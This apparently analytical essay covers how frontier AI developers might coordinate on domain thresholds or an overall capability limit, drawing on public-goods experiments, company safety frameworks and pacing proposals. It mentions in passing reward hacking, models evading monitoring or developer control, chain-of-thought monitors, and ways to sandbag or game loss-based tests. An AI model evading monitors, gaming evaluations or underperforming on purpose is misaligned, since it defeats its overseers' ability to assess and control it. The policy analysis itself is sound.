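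Players in this simulation copy successful neighbours, which isn't how developers choose their policies, but the simulation does show a real weakness of the known cliff. If an agreement needs every developer and one refuses, the others have no reason to continue under a cliff, whereas under a smooth curve they still get some benefit.

### Several targets at once

A staircase has several thresholds, and two experiments suggest that having more than one target makes cooperation harder. Normann and Rau (2015), in *Simultaneous and Sequential Contributions to Step-level Public Goods*, had pairs of players contribute to a shared benefit that came in either one step or two. Adding the second step led players to contribute more, but it didn't improve provision and it reduced their earnings. This fits the calculation for a single round, where self-interested players can't sustain the higher steps,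 so trying to reach them can waste money.

Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2014), in *Donor Coordination in Project Funding*, studied larger groups choosing among several projects. In each of 12 rounds, the four players in a group received 55 tokens apiece. A project paid out only if the group gave it at least 132 tokens, and players lost anything they gave to a project that fell short. Groups funded a project in 81% of rounds when there was only one, but in only 48% when there were four identical ones. In the first round, no group with four projects funded any of them, because the players hadn't agreed on which to support.

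Making one project stand out helped most when it paid a higher bonus than the other three, which returned the success rate to 81%. When the computer recommended one of four identical projects at random, groups succeeded in 63% of rounds, although with 12 groups in each version the improvement could be due to chance. When the project that stood out paid less than the others, players mostly ignored it, and groups funded a project in only 38% of rounds.

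These groups could afford only one project, but AI developers would want to prevent harm in all four domains. The researchers therefore ran another version in which each player had 220 tokens, enough for the group to fund all four projects. Groups funded at least one project in 77% of rounds but all four in only 24%. Developers who tried to agree on every domain at once might likewise agree on only some, settling the most prominent first.

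Taking turns can help when the benefit comes in steps. Normann and Rau found that pairs did better when one player moved first and the other could see the choice. *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods* reports the same for groups of five that needed at least three contributors. But *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009) found that, as predicted, taking turns reduced total contributions when two players gave to a good whose benefits grew smoothly. On a smooth curve, the first player can give little and leave the other to contribute more, while near a known threshold, the second player can see that their contribution will decide whether the threshold is reached.

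A developer that holds back first may therefore encourage its rivals to do the same near a known threshold, but allow them to hold back less on a smooth curve. Taking turns differs from agreeing on a series of targets, and neither of the experiments with steps tested such an agreement, so the case for staged agreement still rests on the arithmetic.

### Paying to find the threshold

Developers could try to reduce the uncertainty before they negotiate. Suppose a study reveals the exact threshold to everyone in the ten-player game, where it lies between 50 and 150. Each developer's fair share is then 10 on average and never more than 15, so cooperation can hold. Each developer saves 5 on average, so the study is worth up to 50 to the group. If it costs 20, no developer will pay for it alone, even though an even split would cost each only 2.

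A study that only partly reduces the uncertainty may achieve nothing. Narrowing the range from 100 units to 20 removes four-fifths of the uncertainty, but a unit of restraint still returns only 0.75, so nobody gives. Barrett and Dannenberg raise the same concern about early warnings of climate tipping points, which may come too late or leave too much uncertainty to change anyone's behaviour.

*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with a computer model instead of human players. The simulated players formed groups of eight. Contributing cost a tenth of a player's money, and players could also pay to learn how many contributors their group needed. When this information cost a hundredth of a player's money, groups succeeded more often than when it was not for sale, at almost every level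 of risk. When it cost as much as contributing, they succeeded less often than when it was not for sale.

When players shared what they learned with their group, cooperation began at lower levels of risk, because one informed player could coordinate everyone. Sharing also let others avoid paying for the information. Below the level of risk at which cooperation began, players who bought information earned less than those who relied on them. False information was very damaging, especially when well-connected players falsely reported that no contributors were needed. An AI developer might have a commercial reason to give similar reassurance about its own models.

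The paper also cites an experiment by Xu and Stangenberg (2025) in which human players could pay to learn the exact value of an uncertain threshold. Groups provided the shared benefit more often when they had this option, and more often still when players could see who had used it. This suggests that developers should disclose which studies they have done, as well as the results.

How people use the information depends on how much risk they accept. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) modelled players who paid to learn the size of a risk and contributed only if it exceeded the level they would tolerate. Cooperation increased when these players tolerated little risk. Players who tolerated a lot of risk reduced cooperation below the level in a population where nobody checked, because they used the information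 mainly to find out when they could stop contributing.

### From student groups to AI developers

The experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold can destroy cooperation among people who understand the game, can talk and would all gain by working together. We can't infer from them how likely AI developers are to cooperate, because developers face different stakes and rivals.

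Some of the differences make cooperation easier for developers. Fewer than ten are at the frontier, and Milinski told IPS News that cooperation declines as groups get larger, though he added that real negotiations are much more complicated than his game. Developers also deal with one another repeatedly, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's students made one anonymous decision that counted. Suppose the game with a threshold between 75 and 125 repeats every year. A developer that withdraws its 12.5 units gains 8.75 that year after allowing for the added risk. If the others then stop cooperating, it loses 2.5 in each later year, so cheating leaves it worse off overall if it expects the game to last at least four more years. But an irreversible disaster might leave no later rounds in which to punish anyone.

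Other differences make cooperation harder. The students saw what everyone had contributed, while a developer can train a model in secret. The students also knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that earlier studies of uncertain thresholds gave players a known probability distribution. Nobody can give AI developers such a distribution, and Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite evidence that cooperation suffers especially when players don't know the odds. Some developers may not believe there is a threshold at all.

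In the experiments, a player who kept their money gained nothing at the others' expense, but a developer that keeps going while its rivals pause can take their customers. If everyone pauses, no developer loses customers to a rival, so each loses less than it would by pausing alone. This makes an agreement more valuable but doesn't make cheating less tempting.

Developers could also create a threshold of their own, such as a monitoring system that works only if enough of them join. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of protection in a game where risk rises smoothly with the number of free riders. Contributing to the protection was worthwhile mainly for the player who completed the required number. When nobody else was contributing and one player couldn't activate the protection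 alone, making it more effective did not help it get started. Developers would therefore need commitments from several participants before starting such a system.

The other remedy is to penalise those who withdraw. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer by restricting trade with countries outside the treaty. In the ten-player game, when the threshold lies between 50 and 150, a developer that drops out of full restraint saves 1 per unit and bears only 0.15 of added risk, so a penalty of 0.85 per unit would remove the incentive to do so. If research narrows the range to 50 units, the necessary penalty falls to 0.70, and at 20 units it falls to 0.25. Research that is too imprecise to restore cooperation by itself can therefore still make an agreement much easier to enforce.

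## Coordinating on separate domain thresholds

AI companies already set policy thresholds one domain at a time, so an agreement on separate thresholds could build on these. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies. Anterola and colleagues report that nine of the policies contain capability thresholds and eight say when the company would halt development. But each company chose its own wording and tests. To coordinate, the companies would need thresholds that outsiders can compare, and preferably the same ones.

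### What the companies have written down

The table gives shortened versions of the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical.

| Domain | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
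|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the technical work without people | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons. Upper: replaces the scarce experts needed for new weapons |
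| Cybersecurity | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws. Critical: does this to many hardened systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
| Persuasion | None | Can change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
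| Autonomy (AI research) | High: worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Replaces all research staff at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress |

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by a model's capability, so testing the model can largely settle whether it has crossed them. Google DeepMind defines its cyber thresholds by an outcome, which also depends on who can use the model and how many of them would misuse it. For AI research, all three companies have a threshold based on the rate of progress.

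The companies also differ in how much proof they require. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence that it qualified, and Anthropic took the same precaution with Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its biological threshold. All three judgments could be correct, since the models and thresholds were different, but an outsider can't use them to rank the models by danger.

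Anthropic's threshold for autonomy outside research covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage and make a later catastrophe irreversibly more likely. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access. OpenAI had no threshold for long-range autonomy or self-replication when it published version 2 of its framework, but it was developing tests for them.

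Persuasion gets the least consistent treatment. The first version of OpenAI's framework had a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. Version 2 dropped the category because OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm. OpenAI now relies on rules for its models' behaviour, investigations of influence operations and limits on political campaigning. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that much of the response has to come from society but argues that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". OpenAI has a point that nobody has located a danger threshold for persuasion, but that is a poor reason to stop tracking the capability, because the threshold can be left blank.

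In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic mentioned sophisticated cyberattacks but said the exact threshold and safeguards were unclear. It removed the category in version 3.0, in February 2026, without settling the question. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Anthropic has no cyber threshold. This is true of the policy but a little too strong overall, because Anthropic also publishes a separate framework, to comply with California law, that covers cyber offence and sorts models' capabilities into tiers.

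### How the thresholds worked in 2026

Two models released in April 2026 showed how much the wording of a threshold matters. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a restricted-access programme. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in the simulated network attack and, as Anterola and colleagues read it, also met OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic was free to restrict Mythos Preview, but the model triggered nothing in the company's own policy.

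On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical, its higher threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt risky actions. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released the model with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

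The threshold did make OpenAI act before it was certain. But the framework had not specified what the company would do at the Critical level, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted when version 2 appeared. OpenAI therefore worked out much of its response while already using the model internally. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs and that it is now rewriting the framework. A rival deciding whether to match OpenAI's restraint would have needed to know in advance both the threshold and what OpenAI would do on reaching it.

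### What the law adds

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to covering all four domains. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, covers the code's four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines capability tiers, including at least one that its models have not reached, and estimates when they will reach it.

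The code lets developers set the level of each tier. For cybersecurity, METR gives the example of a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. That was ambitious in 2025. By November 2026, public models could complete software tasks of up to 27 hours, so they may well have passed a similar level in hacking. The rule that one tier must always be ahead of current models is useful because it forces developers to keep moving their thresholds.

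California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California counts only harm from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. This list does not include persuasion, and it also seems to leave out cyberattacks that a criminal directs step by step with a model's help.

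Anthropic declines to use the legal definition in its own policy. It reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and its upper biological threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. An attack that killed 100 people would count as a catastrophe under California's definition but fall far below that threshold.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate it. The law sets no common threshold, so developers that promise less have fewer commitments they can be fined for breaking. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

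### A proposal for common minimum thresholds

Anterola and colleagues want every company to accept the same minimum thresholds and measure them the same way, but be free to set stricter ones. They worry that if one company adopts a threshold that is weak or can't be checked, its rivals will face pressure to match it. A common minimum would limit how far standards could fall.

Their cyber proposal is the most complete. It has several levels, and a model reaches the lowest if it can complete the simulated network attack at all. Before the test, an auditor would set the software, the number of runs and a budget of 100 million tokens, because a company could otherwise keep its model below a threshold by testing it on a small budget. Higher levels cover finding unknown flaws without help and breaking into hardened targets.

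To prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result, the researchers would apply the lowest threshold only when the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero. This safeguard has no effect, because with the type of interval they chose, one success in any number of runs puts the lower end above zero. One success in ten, for example, gives a range from 0.3% to 45%.

That rule is sensible anyway, because a model that has completed the attack once can do it. The bigger danger is missing a capable model. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, ten runs have only a 40% chance of producing a success, while 50 runs have a 92% chance. The number of runs largely determines how capable a model can become before anyone notices, so the companies would have to agree on that number as well as the test.

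An auditor would also need to check the safeguards by measuring how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often monitoring misses an attack, how easily users can get around the filters, and how well the company protects customer accounts and the model itself. Some of these figures may not be public. The researchers think the cyber threshold can be checked now but not enforced, because no public body can compel such audits and punish a company that falls below a shared minimum.

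For biology, the proposal only specifies how a threshold would work. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates, including the uncertainty. The threshold would apply if, for example, the simulation gave at least a 10% chance that the model doubles an attacker's chance of success. Help would count only at the stages that still stop attackers, such as obtaining materials, so help with planning alone would not count.

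Those estimates don't exist yet, and the existing studies all have limitations. One compared attackers with and without AI but judged only whole plans. Anthropic's trials cover more of the process, but nobody else can repeat them. The three companies already describe their novice thresholds in similar terms, so the obstacle in biology is measurement more than disagreement. Until someone solves the measurement problem, companies could agree to treat strong models as if they had crossed the threshold, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do.

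The researchers think a common threshold for AI research is achievable now. They chose the least demanding of the three companies' thresholds, the fivefold pace described earlier, because all three have in effect accepted it. This makes agreement easy, but a developer could move at four times its old pace for a year, gaining three extra years of progress, without crossing the threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met its own threshold of double the pace, which would not have been enough to cross the common one.

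A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower, so an auditor would need the dates when models became available inside the company. I would add a slower test alongside the fast one, such as one extra year of progress over any 12 months, since Anthropic already uses roughly that standard.

### How measurable the thresholds are

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%.

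The results for thresholds were worse than the overall scores suggest. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. For example, Google DeepMind's thresholds use the phrase "severe scale", so two careful auditors could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

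These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The researchers work at SaferAI, which helped develop the standard they applied. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. That rewrite probably didn't make the thresholds easier to measure, since Anthropic now says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will determine whether a model has crossed them.

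Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each measure of risk with a measure of the safeguards, so that a given level of risk requires a given level of safeguards. An agreement on cybersecurity might read, with invented numbers: "If a model completes the simulated attack in any of 50 runs at 100 million tokens, the developer will offer it only to vetted users, and an auditor must confirm that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unqualified applicants get access." A rival could check every part of this agreement.

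### Why companies might start with domains

Safeguards are mostly specific to a domain. Filtering virology questions or screening DNA orders does nothing to stop a cyberattack. At the High level, OpenAI's framework requires security controls and protection against misuse for biology, but only security controls for AI research. A threshold in one domain therefore lets a company restrict the dangerous use without restricting most customers.

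Separate thresholds also let companies start with cybersecurity, the domain they can measure best. An agreement on cybersecurity could survive if talks on biology failed. The project-funding experiments also support starting with one prominent domain.

Another advantage of a written threshold over a danger threshold is that everybody can know exactly where it is. Crossing a written threshold does not itself cause a disaster, so fear of disaster will not hold the agreement together as it does in the game with a known cliff. But cheating becomes visible, so rivals can respond by withdrawing their own restraint, or a regulator can impose a penalty.

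Some of Anthropic's commitments already depend on what its competitors do. If it is about to develop a model that crosses its research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it has promised to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It has also made commitments for cases where it is confident that other developers are meeting its recommended standards. It warns that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. Shared tests and outside audits would supply some of that information, so they could trigger commitments that are now mostly hypothetical.

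### What separate thresholds miss

Safeguards tied to a threshold do not address harm that occurs below it. In the earlier four-domain example, suppose safeguards in each domain begin when models are as likely as not to have passed that domain's danger threshold. Just below level 60, safeguards cover cybersecurity and persuasion but not biology or autonomy, which account for about 25 of the 52 units of expected harm.

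Companies could reduce this gap by acting earlier. If safeguards began at a 10% chance, the uncovered harm would never exceed about 5 units. However, restrictions would begin 13 levels sooner in biology and 19 levels sooner in autonomy, and would obstruct harmless work in the meantime. Lower thresholds therefore do answer the objection, but they require much earlier restrictions where the danger threshold is poorly known.

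The legal definitions leave a similar gap, because almost all the cyber harm in Anterola and colleagues' estimate comes from attacks that each do less than $1 billion of damage. An agreement on cybersecurity should therefore also track total yearly losses.

A list of domains can also miss some risks. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. The European code partly addresses this by requiring developers to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. Open-ended testing can reveal unexpected dangers, but nobody can set a threshold in advance for a danger that nobody has thought of. Dangerous combinations of capabilities raise the same difficulty.

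The most practical objection is that each company can interpret a vague threshold in its own way, or rewrite it. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its upper biological threshold, read literally, described "many models already". It judged that this reading did not match the danger it had in mind, and in May it changed the threshold from models that could significantly help expert-backed teams to models that can replace world-leading specialists.

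The research threshold moved in the same direction. In April, it required progress at twice the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. By July, progress also had to be twice the fastest sustained pace the company had seen without such help, and further acceleration had to be likely, whereas before it only had to be possible.

Both new versions are clearer. The biological one specifies the kind of team it means and how few specialists could do the work otherwise. Anthropic also publishes its changes, so outsiders can follow them. But both revisions made the thresholds harder to cross while models were approaching them. GovAI feared that other companies would use Anthropic's February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and several of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored already measure risk relative to competitors.

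A common threshold would make this harder, because no company could change it alone. The companies would still need a way to revise it together, since tests go out of date within months. They could agree to keep the old threshold in force until an independent body approves its replacement, so that a delay in updating the test never leaves a domain without a threshold.

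## Coordinating on one overall limit

Separate thresholds cover only the dangers someone has listed. A limit on general capability also covers dangers nobody has listed, and it doesn't require working out which danger is closest. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, two Anthropic leaders, and the forecasting group AI Futures Project all published ideas for such limits.

### What the proposals would measure

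A limit needs a measure, somebody to check it and a condition for lifting it. The table compares the main proposals. (Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee.)

| Proposal | What is measured | Who checks | What lifts the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: common limits | Pretraining loss and other measurements | Nobody named | A concrete advance in understanding and monitoring AI |
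| Anthropic: waiting period | Time since a much more capable model finished training | Embedded evaluators and a government agency | 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decides |
| Anthropic: capability thresholds | General capability and other measures | Embedded evaluators and independent testers | Matching gains in safety and security |
| AI Futures Project: computing shares | Computing power spent on customers and on published safety work | Outside auditors | The government changes the shares as models improve |
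| AI Futures Project: maximum risk | Estimated chance of an existential catastrophe | Outside risk assessors | An assessment that the risk is below the maximum |

In November, Pachocki presented OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on a first limit, measured by pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text before its later training), and state what they must achieve before going past it. His example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He expects today's auditing methods to get worse as models improve, so the limit would hold until better ones exist. He did not give a number for the limit, and Davidmanheim notes that OpenAI staff quickly added that this was not yet a specific proposal. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out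 that OpenAI made no provision for outside checks.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), he wants to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Limits on these two figures would restrict how a company works, whatever model it is building.

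In September, Amodei set out a three-step plan. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei's second essay, in November, outlined legislation that includes a waiting period during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, with an exemption for safety and security work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises another principle from the essay, under which capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models that lacked matching gains in safety and security.

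The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with simpler rules and eventually replacing them with a limit on risk itself. Companies would temporarily pause improving frontier models, then follow one of two longer-lasting rules. The first would make them use perhaps 70% of their computing power to run models for customers and 25% for safety research that they must publish, leaving 5% for everything else. The second would let them use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

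### How much time a waiting period buys

The waiting period would probably give developers much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing would provide before models reached critical levels of capability. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

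The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly behind the new one. Suppose AI makes research four times as fast as it would be without AI, and this multiplier doubles every six months. A company whose best usable model is 60 days old still works about 3.2 times as fast as it would without AI, so it loses only a fifth of its speed.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports similar results. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run amounts to an overall delay of only two or three days,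 because the rest of its research continues, though this is probably a slight underestimate.

Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But if the model is even roughly right, gaining a year would require waiting much longer than 90 days. Lifland prefers an immediate pause in AI research, followed by talks with China, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

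### The training that loss leaves out

Pretraining loss can rank models' capabilities in the wrong order. In the figures that oaoage reproduces from Kaplan, GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 had a higher loss, about 0.902, but scored 149. A minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Loss can also miss differences in capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

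Later training, especially reinforcement learning, accounts for most of these differences. Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model rewarded for high scores can learn to exploit the scoring without doing the task properly.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing pretrained models may be good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems without breaking the perplexity limit. They still support the limit because, though incomplete, it would not be harmful, and a first standard would make it easier to add others.

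That reply is reasonable if the other limits follow soon. Ivanov's study of open-weight models found that capability scores at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the best scores overall. A limit on loss might therefore have halved the rate of progress among those models, or slowed it less if developers had put the saved effort into later training.

### Scores that companies can't compare, or might fake

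The losses of different companies' models are not directly comparable, so a single loss limit would be stricter for some companies than for others. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test. Until then, Mowshowitz suggests tracking how loss changes within each company's own model family. Kaplan also considers only the slopes of the loss curves comparable.

An agreement on slopes should use percentage changes in loss, because absolute changes depend on how each model splits words into tokens. Suppose two models both raise the probability they give to a word from 25% to 50%. The loss per token falls by 0.69 for a model that treats the word as one token, but by only 0.35 for a model that splits it into two. Both losses halve, so the percentage change is the same.

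Gaming is harder to prevent. Companies normally want high scores, but near a limit they would want their models to look weak. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would give Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable.

An auditor would notice that trick. Changing how the company splits text into tokens, or training the model to predict several tokens at once, would be harder to judge because a company could do either for innocent reasons. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thought a company could easily worsen its model's loss while hardly affecting the capabilities it cared about. Davidmanheim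 agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thought most other measures were even easier to game.

A trustworthy auditor may be unable to publish its evidence. METR could freely report its main conclusions about risk at Anthropic, but could not freely share most of the important evidence. Under an overall limit, rivals would likewise have to trust the auditor's verdict without seeing much of the evidence behind it, much as banks rely on supervisors who see their competitors' private accounts.

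Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself and observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A limit that froze every developer in place would preserve Anthropic's lead. Limits could still be worthwhile, but this is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set their level.

### Progress that builds up under a limit

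The overhang under a limit would mainly be better methods that developers had discovered but not yet used in a stronger model. Rivals could steal these methods in the meantime.

If developers stopped at a loss of 0.70 for six months while their methods kept improving, the first model after the limit was lifted could have a loss of about 0.62, and nobody would have tested a model in between. This estimate assumes that loss would keep falling by about 0.156 a year, the recent rate that Cotra and Denain found for OpenAI. It probably overstates the drop, since part of the recent fall may be OpenAI catching up after slow years. In the invented four-domain example, a single release that went straight from level 50 to level 70 would add 44 units of expected harm.

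Most ways of slowing AI create an overhang, meaning resources or models that developers could use to speed up again quickly. Companies that have to move computing power from research to customers can move it back, and a waiting period leaves them with finished models that they could start using immediately. The overhang would be somewhat smaller under Pachocki's limit than under a limit on all capability, because developers could still use their improvements to later training.

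Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Suppose models would normally reach danger threshold A in month 12, B in month 24 and C in month 36. If developers stop for a year after reaching A and then progress at twice the normal pace, they reach B in month 30 and C in month 36. The limit delays B by six months and makes no threshold arrive earlier. However, only six months then separate B from C, so people have half as long to learn from B.

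The overhang does less damage if governments lift the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict improvements in pretraining methods, while Stein-Perlman and Lifland favour caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Those caps would slow the discoveries, so they answer this objection better than a limit on finished models does.

### Setting a level without knowing the dangers

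As Yudkowsky objected, no one predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so there is little basis for choosing a limit of 0.70 over 0.72. Larsen and colleagues treat the choice as a question of when to start slowing down, and they would start now because methods for controlling AI, companies' security and society are not ready. That reasoning will satisfy people who already think AI is moving too fast, but not a company that wants to know why it must stop at a particular number.

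Uncertainty about the capability scale is a bigger problem for a limit on the speed of progress than for a fixed limit. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ, on which going from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain as going from 85 to 100. A rule that let models gain ten points a year could therefore allow a small improvement one year and a large one the next. A fixed limit only requires the scale to rank models correctly.

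### Limiting capability or limiting harm

A limit on total expected harm takes safeguards into account, so a developer can build a more capable model if it also makes that model safer. A capability limit would stop the model regardless of its safeguards. Lifland and colleagues call their capability and computing rules "imperfect proxies" for risk and consider a well-run limit on risk the ideal. Such a limit would, for example, encourage developers to agree on safer methods even if those needed ten times as much computing power.

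The four-domain example shows how much the choice of stopping rule matters. The central estimates of the danger thresholds are 40 for cybersecurity, 50 for persuasion, 60 for biology and 75 for autonomy, and passing them adds 20, 10, 40 and 30 units of harm, respectively. The table compares three stopping rules, first without and then with safeguards that prevent 80% of the cyber harm.

| Rule | Stops at level | Expected harm there | Stops at, with cyber safeguards | Expected harm there |
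|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when models are as likely as not to have passed any one threshold | 40 | 14 | 40 | 6 |
| Stop at a fixed capability of 59 | 59 | 49 | 59 | 34 |
| Stop when total expected harm reaches 50 | 59 | 50 | 66 | 50 |

The first rule depends only on the lowest threshold. If developers removed the cyber danger and regulators took it off the list, the rule would next stop them at level 50 because of persuasion, which does the least harm of the four. Developers would therefore have a reason to work on whichever danger comes first, or to argue that it should not be on the list. The rule also uses only the central estimate of each threshold, which leaves out how uncertain that estimate is.

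Under the fixed limit, safeguards reduce expected harm to the public from 49 units to 34, but they don't allow the developer to build anything stronger. Its reasons for adding them have to come from elsewhere, such as its customers, the law or its own conscience. But the developer also gains nothing by exaggerating how well its safeguards work.

The cap on total harm gives developers the strongest reason to improve safeguards, especially where the harm is greatest. Preventing 80% of the biological harm instead of 80% of the cyber harm would let them continue to level 73. But they use up the whole safety gain by building stronger models, so expected harm returns to 50 units. If the cyber safeguards then failed at level 66, expected harm would be about 16 units above the cap.

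This rule also depends on the harm estimates, which are the weakest numbers in the calculation. If biology turned out to be ten times as harmful as the analyst assumed, models would reach the cap at about level 46 instead of 59. A company that supplied its own estimates would have a reason to choose low ones. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that risk assessment is subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could therefore misuse such a limit. In December, Lifland linked to a post arguing that letting developers advance by making a case for safety is the wrong way to pace AI for now.

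A cap on harm must also apply to all developers combined. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a rule that companies must incur less than a 1% existential risk per month. A single company at that limit would create a risk of about 11% a year. If the rule applied to each company separately and five of them ran independent risks at the limit, the combined risk would be about 45% a year. Under a combined cap, somebody would have to divide the permitted risk among companies that would each want a larger share.

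Legal liability for damage also rewards safeguards, without anyone having to estimate the harm in advance. Amodei wants new laws to leave liability in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but thinks liability is not enough on its own because the incentives do not match. A court can't collect more than a company is worth, so liability deters the largest disasters least.

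### Using an overall limit and domain thresholds together

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) suggests using three tools in sequence: limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and limits on the speed of progress. Input limits are easy to measure and agree on, but Leicht thinks companies could game them fairly easily, which is a reason not to rely on them alone.

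General capability could also determine when testing starts, while the results in each domain determine the safeguards. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a rule that could trigger the testing. When a model is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its tests, the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies that exact version. The developer may then use the model only for safety testing for a set period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. It would face a penalty for wrongly claiming that a model was exempt.

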